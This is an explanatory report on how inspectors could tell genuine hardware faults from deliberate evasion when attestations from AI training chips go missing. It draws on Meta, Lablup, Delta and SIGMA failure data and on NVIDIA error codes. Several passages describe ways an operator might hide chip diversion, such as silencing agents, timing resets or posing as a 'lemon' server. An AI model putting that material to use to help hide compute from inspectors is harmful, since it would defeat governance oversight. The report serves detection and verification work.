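# Telling hardware faults from deliberate evasion when AI chip attestations go missing

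## What an attestation gap is and what can cause one

Attestation is how a computer chip proves to a distant party what it is and what software it is running. The chip measures its own firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it), signs the result with a secret key and sends it off. Attestations from the processors that train and run AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), could let an outsider check that a data centre still holds the chips it declared and that their firmware is unaltered. The operator is the company or state body that runs the chips, and the inspector is whoever receives the attestations and judges from them whether the operator kept the rules. A chip that attests on a schedule produces an attestation stream, and a gap is a period in which expected attestations do not arrive or the inspector cannot validate them.

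Chips break, servers crash and technicians pull out cables, so gaps occur at every honest site. An operator who wants to move chips to an undeclared site, or to use them secretly, may also cause a gap, and the two kinds of gap can look alike to an inspector.

The problem has become a practical one in 2026. In May, NVIDIA gave all its data-centre customers access to a service that attests GPUs across whole data centres (Converge Digest, 2026). The problem also matters to governments. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point to evidence that exporters' customers have diverted AI chips to controlled countries on a large scale, and propose using reports from the chips to support export controls and international agreements. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, addresses the same concern. False accusations also cost money.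 The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, warned in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned.

### How a chip attests

At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip of its make. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that this key certifies further attestation keys, which sign the reports. Anyone can follow the chain of certificates back to the manufacturer to check that a report's signature traces to a genuine chip, which a valid signature alone does not show.

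When the chip starts, each stage of the start-up measures the next piece of firmware by computing its hash before running it. A hash is a short string of digits that changes if even one bit of the firmware does. The chip folds each new hash m into a protected register R by the rule R_new = H(R_old, m), where H is the hash function, so the final value depends on every piece that loaded and the order in which they loaded. Software that starts later cannot set the register to a value of its choice.

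The checking party then sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. The chip puts the nonce in its report with the measurements and signs the whole report. Replaying an earlier report will fail because it contains an old nonce.

Finally, the checking party verifies the certificates, signature and nonce, and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes the manufacturer has published for approved firmware. The usual terms come from *RFC 9334*, published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. In its terms, the chip is the attester, the checking party is the verifier, and the party that acts on the verifier's result is the relying party. An inspector is a relying party and may depend on someone else's verifier.

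### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's service, Fleet Intelligence, follows this pattern. The operator installs an agent, a small program, on each server that holds GPUs. The agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware. The operator's dashboard then shows a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. NVIDIA supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Older Hopper chips send health data such as temperature and errors, but no attestations, so a site with only Hopper chips has none that could go missing.

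NVIDIA built the service for operators who want to monitor their own machines, and it gives them a lot of control. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration* page, the agent attests every 24 hours by default and can do so as often as every five minutes. With one-line changes to a settings file, the operator can turn attestation off, change the interval, or route the traffic through a proxy server of their choice. When NVIDIA announced the product in December 2025, it stressed that customers opt in and that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. An inspector could therefore infer nothing from a disabled agent unless a rule or contract required the operator to keep it running.

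Each report also depends on the GPU, its driver (the software through which the host communicates with the GPU), the host, the management software and the agent all working, and on the network carrying the evidence out. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes three services that must also respond: one verifies the evidence, one supplies the reference values, and one confirms that the certificate behind those values has not been revoked. The IETF's architecture treats an unreachable verifier as a separate failure from bad evidence. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* page lists routine checks for when an agent stops reporting: whether the agent is running, whether the driver has loaded, whether the host can look up NVIDIA's address, and whether a firewall is blocking the connection.

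Network faults can cause attestation gaps. Phala Network, a cloud provider, described in a post-mortem how one such fault cut a host off from the server that supplies certificate data. Every confidential virtual machine on that host lost attestation, and staff did not notice promptly because no alarm covered the connection. Administrative changes can also cause gaps. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 its attestation services would refuse requests without an access key, so an operator who missed the notice risked losing its reports even if all its chips worked properly.

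The number of chips whose attestations stop at the same time is a first clue to what failed. A chip failure stops only that chip's attestations, a host failure stops those of every chip inside the host, and a verifier outage stops those of every site that relies on the verifier. An inspector who receives reports from many operators can recognise a verifier outage almost immediately. The outage doesn't completely clear any operator, since one might use it to hide deliberate evasion.

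### Four observations and their rival explanations

A gap can be a missing report, a late report, a report after a reset, or a report that fails validation. Each has innocent, careless and deliberate explanations. Tampering means deliberate interference with a chip, its reports or the equipment that carries them. Diversion means moving a chip, or its computing time, to an undeclared use. Evasion means any attempt to hide a chip's use from the inspector, with or without tampering.

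| Observation | Fault or maintenance | Network or checker outage | Carelessness | Tampering or diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Dead chip, crashed host, machine off for repair | Cut line, blocked address, verifier down | Attestation switched off, missing access key | Chip moved to another site; agent stopped while the chip runs a hidden job |
| Late report | Hung driver, slow recovery from a crash | Congestion, repeated attempts to connect | Interval longer than agreed | Answer held back until the approved set-up is in place again |
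| Report after a reset | Crash, firmware update, repair | No direct cause, though staff may restart machines in search of a cure | Unannounced restart | Restart into other software and back again |
| Failed validation | Corrupted firmware, a repair that changes the measurements | Reference values or certificate status unavailable | Outdated driver, expired certificate | Altered firmware, forged or replayed report |

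The simplest policy is to treat silence as failure. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft led by the US research corporation MITRE, takes this approach. If a machine sends no evidence for about twice the reporting interval, the system publishes a FAIL and withdraws trust. That takes about two minutes with the paper's default interval of 60 seconds, and would take about two days with NVIDIA's default of 24 hours. The policy suits the paper's purpose of guarding confidential data, because a machine that has merely crashed loses access to decryption keys only until it attests again. But an automatic FAIL doesn't help an inspector who is considering an accusation and needs to know why the machine stopped reporting.

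A late report provides more information than no report. If it answers a fresh nonce and passes, it shows that the chip existed and had approved firmware at some moment after the challenge was sent. It doesn't show what happened between the previous report and that moment, but it does limit the unexplained time. The shorter that time is, the fewer places anyone could have taken the chip and brought it back from.

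A reset interrupts the attestation record even when every report arrives on time. Spina and colleagues treat any restart as a new session, in which report numbering starts over and the verifier must not carry over any earlier trust. How much of the lost history an inspector can recover depends on the server's boot records, counters and clocks. Operators may reset a device for ordinary reasons, including the manufacturer's own advice. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users whose measurements do not match to reset the device, reload the driver and try again. An honest operator who follows this advice will therefore produce a failed validation, then a reset and a new report.

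Failed validation is often innocent, although it sounds the most incriminating of the four. The same guide lists incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes of a single error, a mismatch between measurements and reference values. NVIDIA's own repairs have caused this error. On some Hopper chips, NVIDIA permanently disables faulty memory channels by programming fuses, which changes the chip's physical measurements. Drivers older than version r550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so the repaired chip fails attestation. NVIDIA issued an advisory telling customers that these failures were not security breaches.

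A harder case comes from NVIDIA's public issue tracker. In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, lripoll96 (2026) described an H100, a Hopper chip, rented from Google's cloud. It passed attestation after a fresh start but failed after reboots on 19 February and 2 March 2026. Only one firmware measurement was wrong, and the signature, certificates and nonce were all valid. Further reboots did not help, though a full stop and start had fixed the February failure. The wrong value was identical both times, so the user inferred a systematic cause rather than random corruption. That inference is sound, but it does not rule out tampering, because deliberately modified firmware would also produce the same wrong value every time. The better evidence of innocence is the pattern of the failure, mainly that it followed reboots and disappeared after a full restart. The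 case suggests that a single failed report can establish little, though it is one user's account and includes no diagnosis from NVIDIA.

### Presence and workload

A chip can pass every check while it trains a forbidden AI model. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything in an attestation result, including the chip's model and unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements and nonce match, and whether the debugging facilities are off. The result doesn't include the chip's location or anything about the job, such as the AI model, the data or the number of operations. This kind of attestation shows only that a particular genuine chip with approved firmware responded from an unspecified location.

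Workload attestation would cover what the chip computes. O'Gara and colleagues treat it as separate from reports of location or of how chips are connected, and it would have to include details such as the amount of computing, the data and the training techniques. Spina and colleagues divide the evidence into the platform, the software image loaded on it, and its behaviour while running. Their behavioural checks look for departures from an expected profile, so a program that stays within the profile passes. They also note that GPU-specific evidence, such as memory access patterns, has no standard yet. Proof that a program runs unaltered doesn't show what the program does, so somebody also has to audit the code. Gloria Z considers auditing the underlying hardware the biggest unsolved problem.

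What a gap can hide depends on the kind of attestation. Under presence attestation, an operator can divert computing time without causing a gap, because the chip only has to respond to a daily challenge and the operator can use it for anything the rest of the day. A gap then matters mainly as a sign that the chip has left the site or that someone has changed its firmware. Workload attestation records the computing itself, so what the chip ran during any missing hours is unknown.

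### Weighing a gap

Suppose a site has 1,000 chips that each attest once a day, and that when nobody is cheating, each chip has a 0.2 per cent chance of a gap on any given day. This chance is called the base rate, and it produces two gaps a day on average.

The inspector decides to flag any day with six or more gaps. If gaps occur independently across the chips, the daily count very nearly follows a Poisson distribution (the standard formula for counts of rare events) with mean 2, and 1.66 per cent of honest days have six or more gaps. That is the false alarm rate, the chance that the test flags an honest operator. With one test a day, it means about six false alarms a year.

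If the operator cuts off the reports of five chips to use them unseen, the day's count is five plus the ordinary gaps. The test then misses the violation only if there are no ordinary gaps that day, which has probability e^−2, or 13.5 per cent. The detection probability, the chance that the test flags a real violation of this size, is therefore 86.5 per cent. Lowering the threshold to five gaps would catch every such case but raise the number of false alarms to about 19 a year.

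The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under tampering than under ordinary faults. For a flagged day it is 86.5 divided by 1.66, or about 52. The odds of guilt are not 52 to 1, because they also depend on how likely tampering was before the flag. If the operator cheats on one day in a thousand, then 1,000 days produce on average about 17 false alarms and 0.87 true ones, so only about one flag in twenty is genuine. An inspector with other grounds for suspicion would start from a higher probability and could draw a much stronger conclusion from the same flag.

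The example's weakest assumption is that gaps occur independently. Spina and colleagues describe machines with eight GPUs as common, and at a site built from them, one host crash would cause eight gaps, enough to set off the alarm. The base rate of 0.2 per cent is also invented, and a real one has to come from the failure records of large clusters.

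## Meta's training clusters: how often chips fail and which failures silence them

Meta has published some of the fullest failure records from large AI clusters. Its engineers count interruptions, meaning unplanned stops of a training run. Operators watch this number closely because the chips that train a large model usually work in step, so one broken chip can stop thousands of healthy ones. An inspector instead needs the number of gaps in attestations, and has to work it out from which failures stop chips from attesting, how many chips each failure affects and for how long.

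The best-known figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta described 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for work such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were interruptions. The rate per chip follows from the total running time:

16,384 chips × 54 days × 24 hours ≈ 21.2 million chip-hours

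21.2 million chip-hours ÷ 419 interruptions ≈ 50,700 chip-hours per interruption

A single chip would therefore interrupt training about once in six years of continuous use, but the whole cluster stopped about every three hours. If Meta used fewer than 16,384 chips for part of the period, the true rate per chip was somewhat higher.

Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. GPU faults were the largest group. Meta puts their share of the interruptions at 58.7 per cent, but the counts in its table (268 of 419) come to 64 per cent. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the other failures automatically. An honest operator may therefore have automatic logs to show an inspector for most failures, but no staff member who saw them happen.

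### The 2026 figures

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, February 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day across the whole job. With eight GPUs to a server, that is one interruption per 83,000 chip-hours, a rate about 40 per cent lower than Llama 3's.

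Hardware again accounted for 78 per cent of interruptions, but errors in the GPUs' main memory were now the leading cause. Faulty GPU computation, previously the top cause, fell to fourth place, with 7.4 per cent, after Meta's engineers fixed specific faults and isolated malfunctioning chips. An inspector who relied on an old list of causes would soon be wrong about which faults to expect, even for the same operator.

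The paper is mainly about effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress. This share was 95 to 97 per cent on 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. If every chip must stop and restart together, which takes about 10 minutes, the run makes progress for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 per cent of the time.

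Their new method raises this to 80 per cent by dividing the chips into 12 groups, each holding a complete copy of the model. After a failure, all the groups stop for about 3 minutes, then eleven continue while the twelfth spends another 7 minutes recovering. The productive share is therefore (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18, or 80 per cent. The paper's formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, apparently a misprint, since it would give 68 per cent. The team measured the 3-minute stall in a test on 98,000 H100s, but calculated the 80 per cent using the 18-minute estimate as well.

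### Eighteen minutes or fifty

The estimate of one interruption every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs does not follow from the rate measured on 32,000 GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 eight-GPU servers. At the measured rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, the cluster would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. One every 18 minutes would be 80 a day, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the estimate to their studies and production data, but do not show how they reached it.

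An older Meta paper, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), offers a likely explanation. It studied two clusters of A100 GPUs over 11 months. The larger, RSC-1, had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, 12,500 servers would have 81 failures a day, or one every 18 minutes. The match is close enough to suggest that the estimate came from RSC-1 or similar data, though Meta has not said so.

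Another possibility is that each server really does cause more interruptions in a larger cluster, for instance because the network is more complicated. Kokolis and colleagues found evidence against this in jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs, where the time between failures was roughly inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, as it would be if each server's failure rate stayed the same. Nobody has published a comparable test at 100,000 GPUs.

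The choice of rate makes a large difference to an inspector. If a site of 100,000 chips has an interruption every 50 minutes but the inspector expects one every 18, the operator could cause about 50 extra interruptions a day without exceeding the expected number. If the inspector made the opposite mistake, an honest operator would appear to have nearly three times the expected number of failures. The rate also affects effective training time, which at one failure every 50 minutes would be 80 per cent with the old method and 93 per cent with the new one.

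Failure rates also varied widely across Meta's older clusters. RSC-2, which Meta built to the same design as RSC-1 but used for different work, had only 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers per day. RSC-1's monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over a year. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and a few servers with bad network links pushed the rate up in the summer of 2024. Some of the increases came when Meta added health checks, each of which revealed faults that had probably been there all along. Normal rates also differ between operators. An inspector should therefore compare a site with its own recent record and find out when the operator last changed its monitoring.

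### What each failure would silence

Salpekar and colleagues sort 678 interruptions into 16 causes. At the interruption rate they state, this corresponds to about 74 days of training. They did not record whether the affected chips could still have sent attestations, so the grouping below is inferred from the kind of fault.

| What would fall silent | Causes and number of interruptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
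| One chip | GPU main memory 155; faulty GPU computation 50; GPU on-chip memory 8; GPU thermal interface or sensor 1 | 214 (32%) |
| One chip or its whole server | PCIe devices 122 | 122 (18%) |
| A whole server | Host maintenance 42; kernel fault 39; system reboot 38; solid-state drive 30; system memory 2; cooling 2 | 153 (23%) |
| Possibly many servers | Network switch or cable 36 | 36 (5%) |
| Usually nothing | Communication timeouts 61; software bugs 48; numerical errors and silent data corruption 37 | 146 (22%) |
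| Unclear | Unknown 7 | 7 (1%) |

The single-chip group is probably too large. A chip with a memory error can often still respond, except while someone resets it. PCIe connects a server's processor to its GPUs, drives and network cards, and faults on it can affect one device or several. Meta's software responded to these faults by removing the whole server from the training job. But the server may still have power and a network connection, in which case its healthy chips could keep attesting.

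Faults in the kernel, the core of the operating system, silence all eight chips at once. Salpekar and colleagues found that these faults were usually temporary and that a reboot fixed them. The typical result would be eight attestation gaps that start and end together.

Whether a network fault interrupts attestations depends on which network fails. Kokolis and colleagues describe two in each cluster, a back-end network on which GPUs exchange training data and a front-end network for scheduling, storage and ordinary internet traffic. Attestations would normally travel over the front-end network, so a broken back-end cable can stop a training run without causing a gap in them. A broken front-end switch could block attestations from every server behind it, even though all the chips are working. A record of which servers share a switch would help an inspector recognise such a failure, since it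 should cut off all of them and no others.

About a fifth of the interruptions would probably cause no gap. The largest group of these is timeouts in NCCL, NVIDIA's software for exchanging data between GPUs. A timeout occurs when a chip has waited several minutes for a joint operation to finish. Kokolis and colleagues note that the chip reporting the timeout may be working properly, because the delay can come from another chip, the network or a program stuck loading data.

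Silent data corruption is a more serious fault that an inspector would also miss. The chip returns wrong results without reporting an error, and it still passes attestation because its identity and firmware remain valid. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. In Meta's newer data, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to only seven servers. The investigations took several hours to several days. If staff take a server offline to investigate, its attestation gap begins well after the fault, and the operator's account will look odd unless the records connect the two.

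Chips and network links can also slow down without failing. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average. These slowdowns can be very costly for the operator, but the chips still answer challenges.

### NVIDIA's error codes

An operator who has to explain why a chip stopped sending attestations will usually start with its Xid codes. An Xid is a numbered error message that NVIDIA's driver writes to the operating system's log, along with the GPU's address. NVIDIA's *XID Errors* (2024) and *GPU Node Triage* explain the codes and recommend responses. The effects on attestation in this table are again inferences.

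| Code | Meaning | Likely effect on attestation | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | The GPU has "fallen off the bus" | Chip silent | Take the server out of use and investigate; a reboot sometimes helps |
| 119, 120 | The GPU's internal management processor has failed or not replied in time | Chip probably silent | Reset the GPU or switch the server off and on |
| 48 | Memory error that the GPU could not correct | Short gap during the reset | Reset the GPU or reboot |
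| 95 | Uncorrected memory error that may affect several programs | Short gap, often for the whole server | Usually reboot at once |
| 94 | Uncorrected memory error confined to one program | None at first | Restart the program; reset the GPU later |
| 74 (145 and 149 on newer chips) | Fault on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs | Short gap during the reset | Reset the GPU or reboot |
| 43 | Fault in the user's program | None | Restart the program |

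Code 79 is the clearest sign that a chip has stopped responding. The driver logs it after trying to reach a GPU over the PCIe connection and getting no response. NVIDIA lists a failed connection, a failing GPU and driver problems as possible causes. An operator who pulled out a running GPU would presumably produce the same message, so the code is little help in telling a fault from deliberate removal.

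A real hardware fault can look suspicious. Dell's *PowerEdge* support note describes GPUs disappearing from its eight-GPU XE9680 server with codes 74 or 79. They may come back after someone switches the power off and on, and the number of missing GPUs and their slots may change each time. Dell blames errors that are often related to the retimers, components that clean up the electrical signal between the processor and the GPUs, but an inspector might think somebody was swapping cards in and out. A known fault in a server model is good evidence for the operator, especially if other owners of that model report it too.

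Other codes can also mislead. Code 110 is named "security fault", but NVIDIA associates it with hardware failure and recommends undoing any recent hardware changes and doing a cold restart. When one GPU fails, a healthy neighbour may log code 74 because the link between them has gone down. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* tells users to keep the complete message, its time and the surrounding log entries, because the right response can depend on a combination of codes.

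A missing code is not evidence of tampering either. Kokolis and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the PCIe failures that made a GPU inaccessible on RSC-1, and 37 per cent on RSC-2, came without the corresponding Xid. Some servers became unresponsive before any health check could record a reason.

A dishonest operator could also delete or forge Xid messages, because they are ordinary log lines on the operator's own machine. They are more useful as evidence when they agree with records that are harder to change, such as the traces left by a reset.

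### Detection and recovery in a 504-chip cluster

Meta's H100s are Hopper GPUs, which NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence does not attest. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a smaller cluster of B200s, which are Blackwell GPUs and can attest. Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, ran this one with four other organisations. The cluster had 504 GPUs in 63 servers, and its main job was training a language model on 60 of the servers.

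Lablup recorded 17 failure events in 55 days:

- five NVLink faults
- two memory errors
- two GPUs that fell off the bus
- one failure of a GPU's management processor
- two unreachable servers
- five other problems, such as poor performance

The rate was 4.9 events per 1,000 servers per day, about twice Meta's newest figure. The comparison is rough because there were so few events and the definitions of failure differ. Only the two lost GPUs and the two unreachable servers would clearly have caused gaps. If all eight chips in each unreachable server stopped attesting, those four events would have stopped 18 chips from attesting. Most of the NVLink faults would have added a short gap during a reset.

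Other ways of counting give different totals for the same cluster. When Lablup looked at individual servers and times, it found 21 failures in 14 periods of downtime. The training software recorded 23 runs that ended abnormally. All of these are reasonable ways to count failures, but none of them counts gaps in attestation.

Xid codes identified the faulty server and the time in only 10 of the 21 failures. Three more were GPU hardware faults without a code, and four were slowdowns. The cause of the last four, about one in five of the total, remained unknown even though Lablup was collecting about 750 different measurements from the cluster and engineers from five organisations could examine them together. An inspector should therefore expect some unexplained failures even from a careful and honest operator.

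A chip can disappear without logging an error code. Over the 55 days, one GPU replaced 254 rows of failing memory with spare ones, at an accelerating pace, but logged no Xid. The host then stopped recognising the GPU, and staff replaced it. The memory record supports an innocent explanation far better than a bare claim that the chip had died would, because the trouble began weeks before the gap. The record would be even stronger evidence if the inspector had received it as it accumulated.

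The operator usually learns of a failure long before an inspector would. Lablup's monitoring took readings every 30 seconds. In one case, a server's interrupt count fell sharply and its training program stopped at the moment the Xid appeared. Salpekar and colleagues use a tool that gathers data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. When they tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, it identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases. An inspector relying on daily attestations might not notice a failure for a day. An honest operator could therefore report most failures before the inspector knew of them, and a prompt report would leave less time to invent an explanation.

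Recovery took much longer than detection. Lablup's software tried to restart failed jobs automatically, with a median of 11 minutes between attempts. Four of 12 series of attempts succeeded, with a median downtime of 1.9 hours. When staff restarted the job, downtime ranged from almost zero to 53 hours, with a median of 3.3 hours, and some of the longest delays were at night and at weekends. Comparing the two medians is not a fair test of automatic recovery, because it works best on temporary faults and succeeded only four times here.

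These downtimes are for the training job, and a chip's attestation gap can be shorter or longer. A job can resume on a spare server while the broken one waits for repair, or stay down while nearly every chip works. In one case, nobody renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement, so servers could not rejoin the pool. The job did not have the 60 servers it needed, and automatic restarts failed for hours.

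Lablup also describes an honest practice that resembles diversion. Operators kept suspect servers out of the main job by giving them small separate jobs. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. These servers would look normal under presence attestation. Under workload attestation, the inspector would see chips repeatedly leave the declared training run for other work, and would need to know what the small jobs were.

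### How long the gaps last and which end in a reset

Nobody has published a distribution of gap lengths for AI chips. The lengths below combine the measured repair and restart times with rough estimates where no measurement exists.

| Event | Likely length of gap | Reset? |
|---|---|---|
| Brief loss of a network link | Milliseconds to seconds; a repeated attempt should get through | No |
| GPU reset | Minutes (estimate); longer if staff also run tests | Yes, for one or more GPUs |
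| Server crash or reboot | Minutes if software restarts it, hours if it waits for staff (estimate) | Yes, for all eight GPUs |
| Front-end network failure | Minutes to hours (estimate) | No, unless staff restart machines while looking for the fault |
| Suspected data corruption | None at first, then hours or days if staff take the server offline | Usually |
| Replacement of a GPU | Permanent for the old chip | The new chip starts a new record |
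| Repair of another server part | Days or weeks if the vendor must do it (estimate) | Yes |
| Software stall or slow hardware | None | Usually not |

Brief losses of network links are by far the most frequent of these events. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reproduces an industry projection that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would briefly lose an optical link every 12 minutes. Most of these losses would never appear in an inspector's records, as long as the attestation software retries.

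A reset may affect more chips than the fault did. NVIDIA says that Hopper and later GPUs can be reset individually, but some older servers require all the connected GPUs to reset together when a management program is not running. Rebooting an eight-GPU server to recover one lost GPU also interrupts attestations from the seven healthy ones. Those seven should resume within minutes, while the faulty GPU remains offline. After a genuine failure of a single chip, an inspector should therefore often see seven short gaps and one long one, all starting together.

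The reset can also come long after the fault. After a memory error with code 94, NVIDIA advises restarting the affected program immediately but lets the GPU reset wait for a convenient time. The inspector would then see an unexplained reset on a chip that seemed healthy. Before any GPU reset, staff must close every program using the chip, including monitoring programs. Those programs may include the attestation agent, so an operator following the instructions could have to switch off attestation on purpose.

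Large training jobs may cause resets on a much greater scale. In the new method of Salpekar and colleagues, recovery includes rebooting every GPU in the affected group, which had 8,192 GPUs in the test. If "rebooting" means resetting the chips and not just restarting the training program, one broken chip would interrupt the attestation history of thousands.

Replacing a GPU creates a different problem because each chip's identity is fixed in its hardware. The old chip never reports again, and the replacement reports under a new identity. The attestation stream cannot show whether the old chip went to the manufacturer, a scrap dealer or an undeclared site. To find out, the inspector would have to see the chip or a trustworthy record of its return.

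### From interruptions to gaps

Meta's table allows a rough estimate of how often individual chips would go silent. Suppose each fault in the single-chip group silences one chip, each server fault silences eight, and each of the 122 PCIe faults silences between one and eight. Leaving out network and unknown causes, the 678 interruptions would then produce between 1,560 and 2,414 gaps in individual chips' attestations. On any given day, between 0.07 and 0.10 per cent of chips would begin a gap. The invented base rate in the earlier example of 1,000 chips was 0.2 per cent, two to three times as high.

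The number of missing reports could still be far from this range, because it depends on how often the chips attest and how long repairs take. With one attestation a day, a gap of 3.3 hours has a 14 per cent chance of covering the scheduled time. If every gap were that short, about 0.01 per cent of chips would miss a report on a given day. With an attestation every five minutes, nearly all of those gaps would cause at least one missed report.

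Long repairs raise the share of chips missing at any time. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If 2 per cent of servers failed each month and each was away for two weeks, about 0.9 per cent of chips would be missing on any given day. At a site of 100,000 chips, that is more than 900 missing chips, compared with about 10 when gaps are short.

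Interruption counts also leave out some chips, because a spare server, or one already withdrawn for repair, can fail without stopping a training run. Planned maintenance may also stop chips from sending attestations, although the operator can announce it in advance. An inspector would therefore need records of every chip at the site, showing when each one stopped attesting and when it resumed, and could not rely on the training job's log.

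Even with such records, an inspector can't assume that every gap is a separate accident. On RSC-1, Kokolis and colleagues identified 24 "lemon" servers that failed repeatedly. They made up 1.2 per cent of the cluster but affected 13 per cent of daily jobs. Repeated gaps from the same server are therefore a common sign of bad hardware. They would also be a convenient cover for an operator who wanted to use that server secretly, so the inspector would have good reason to examine the server before accepting that it is a lemon.

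## Delta, SIGMA and Ascend: why normal failure rates differ between operators

Meta's records come from one company with thousands of similar servers and an experienced engineering staff. An inspector will also visit sites with newer or older chips, fewer staff and slower repairs, where honest operators have very different failure rates. To judge a gap in attestations at any site, the inspector needs a baseline, which is an estimate of that site's normal failure rate.

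### Two generations of chip in one supercomputer

Delta is a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It has 448 A100 GPUs and 608 of the newer H100s, so it allows a comparison of two chip generations at one site. The usual measure is the mean time between errors, which is the total running time divided by the number of errors. In 895 days, Delta's 106 A100 servers logged 14,821 critical errors:

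106 servers × 895 days × 24 hours ≈ 2.28 million server-hours

2.28 million server-hours ÷ 14,821 errors ≈ 154 server-hours per error

The 152 H100 servers logged 1,821 errors in 146 days, or one per 292 server-hours. On that measure the newer chips look about twice as reliable, but the figures for individual components differ much more.

| Type of error | A100: server-hours between errors | H100: server-hours between errors |
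|---|---|---|
| Memory management unit (code 31) | 257 | 307 |
| GPU System Processor (codes 119, 120) | 590 | 177,536 |
| NVLink (code 74) | 1,185 | No errors logged |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 66,967 | 22,192 |
| Fallen off the bus (code 79) | 227,668 | No errors logged |

The memory management unit controls a program's access to the GPU's memory, and its errors often come from bugs in the user's program. These errors made up 60 per cent of all A100 errors and 95 per cent of all H100 errors, and most of them probably would not stop a chip from attesting. Excluding them, the A100 servers had one error per 382 server-hours and the H100 servers had one per about 6,300, a seventeenfold difference.

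The A100's weakest component was the GPU System Processor, which takes over control tasks from the driver. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta's A100s and its smaller A40s over an earlier period in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. They found that over 99 per cent of this processor's errors either recurred or left the GPU unusable. Firmware bugs can cause these errors, and Delta's engineers often saw them during heavy machine-learning benchmarks. Amazon's cloud division recommends switching the processor off. The H100s logged only three such errors, probably because of better packaging and newer drivers. Three errors are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but they suggest that new hardware and software can almost eliminate a common cause of attestation gaps.

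Uncorrectable memory errors, by contrast, were more frequent on the H100. Each H100 had one about every 89,000 hours, compared with every 283,000 hours for an A100. Most of the difference comes from the H100's larger memory (96 gigabytes against 40), since the time between errors per gigabyte fell by only about a quarter. An inspector who applied an A100 baseline to H100s would therefore expect far too many processor failures and too few memory failures.

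Error counts can also overstate the number of failures. The A100s logged 3,857 errors from the System Processor, but only 31 jobs ran into one. Many entries may be repeats from chips that had already stopped working, because the count merged identical messages only if they came within five seconds of each other.

Availability, the share of time a server can be used, is closer to what an inspector needs because it accounts for how long repairs take. It was 99.4 per cent for the A100 servers and 99.3 per cent for the H100 servers. The H100 servers had errors half as often, but returning one to service took 2.2 hours on average, compared with 0.88 hours for an A100 server. Both availability figures are calculated on the cautious assumption that every critical error takes a server out of use.

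A server that is unavailable for new jobs may still attest. When an A100 failed in October 2022, staff stopped sending new jobs to its server, then rebooted it 23 hours later. The server's other chips could have kept attesting until the reboot. When an H100 had a memory error in November 2024, its server was back in about two minutes.

### SIGMA's first five months

*SIGMA* (2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, describes a system for training AI models on accelerators (chips specialised for AI) that are new to the market. At first, a cluster of more than 1,600 accelerators averaged 5.5 disruptions a day. Half of the jobs that used more than 1,440 accelerators failed within 2.7 hours.

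The longest uninterrupted job on 1,440 to 2,048 accelerators lasted 24 hours in March 2025 and 80 hours in July, though the monthly maximum fell from 37 hours in April to 26 in May. Each figure comes from a single job, so these figures don't show how much the typical job improved.

The improvement does not mean the accelerators became more reliable. Many early jobs had failed within 5 to 20 minutes, which suggested that some servers were faulty before the jobs began. The team started testing servers before assigning them to jobs and excluded the faulty ones. They also automated recovery, which cut the average time to resume a job from 2.5 hours to about 10 minutes. Over the same months, the share of accelerators available for use rose from 86 to about 98 per cent.

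New hardware also fails in ways that nobody has catalogued. *SIGMA* reports that some disruptions had no clear error code and appeared only as ambiguous messages or silent hangs. An honest operator of new hardware will therefore leave more gaps unexplained than an operator of mature NVIDIA chips. An inspector should allow for that before treating a poor explanation as suspicious.

### Comparing the units

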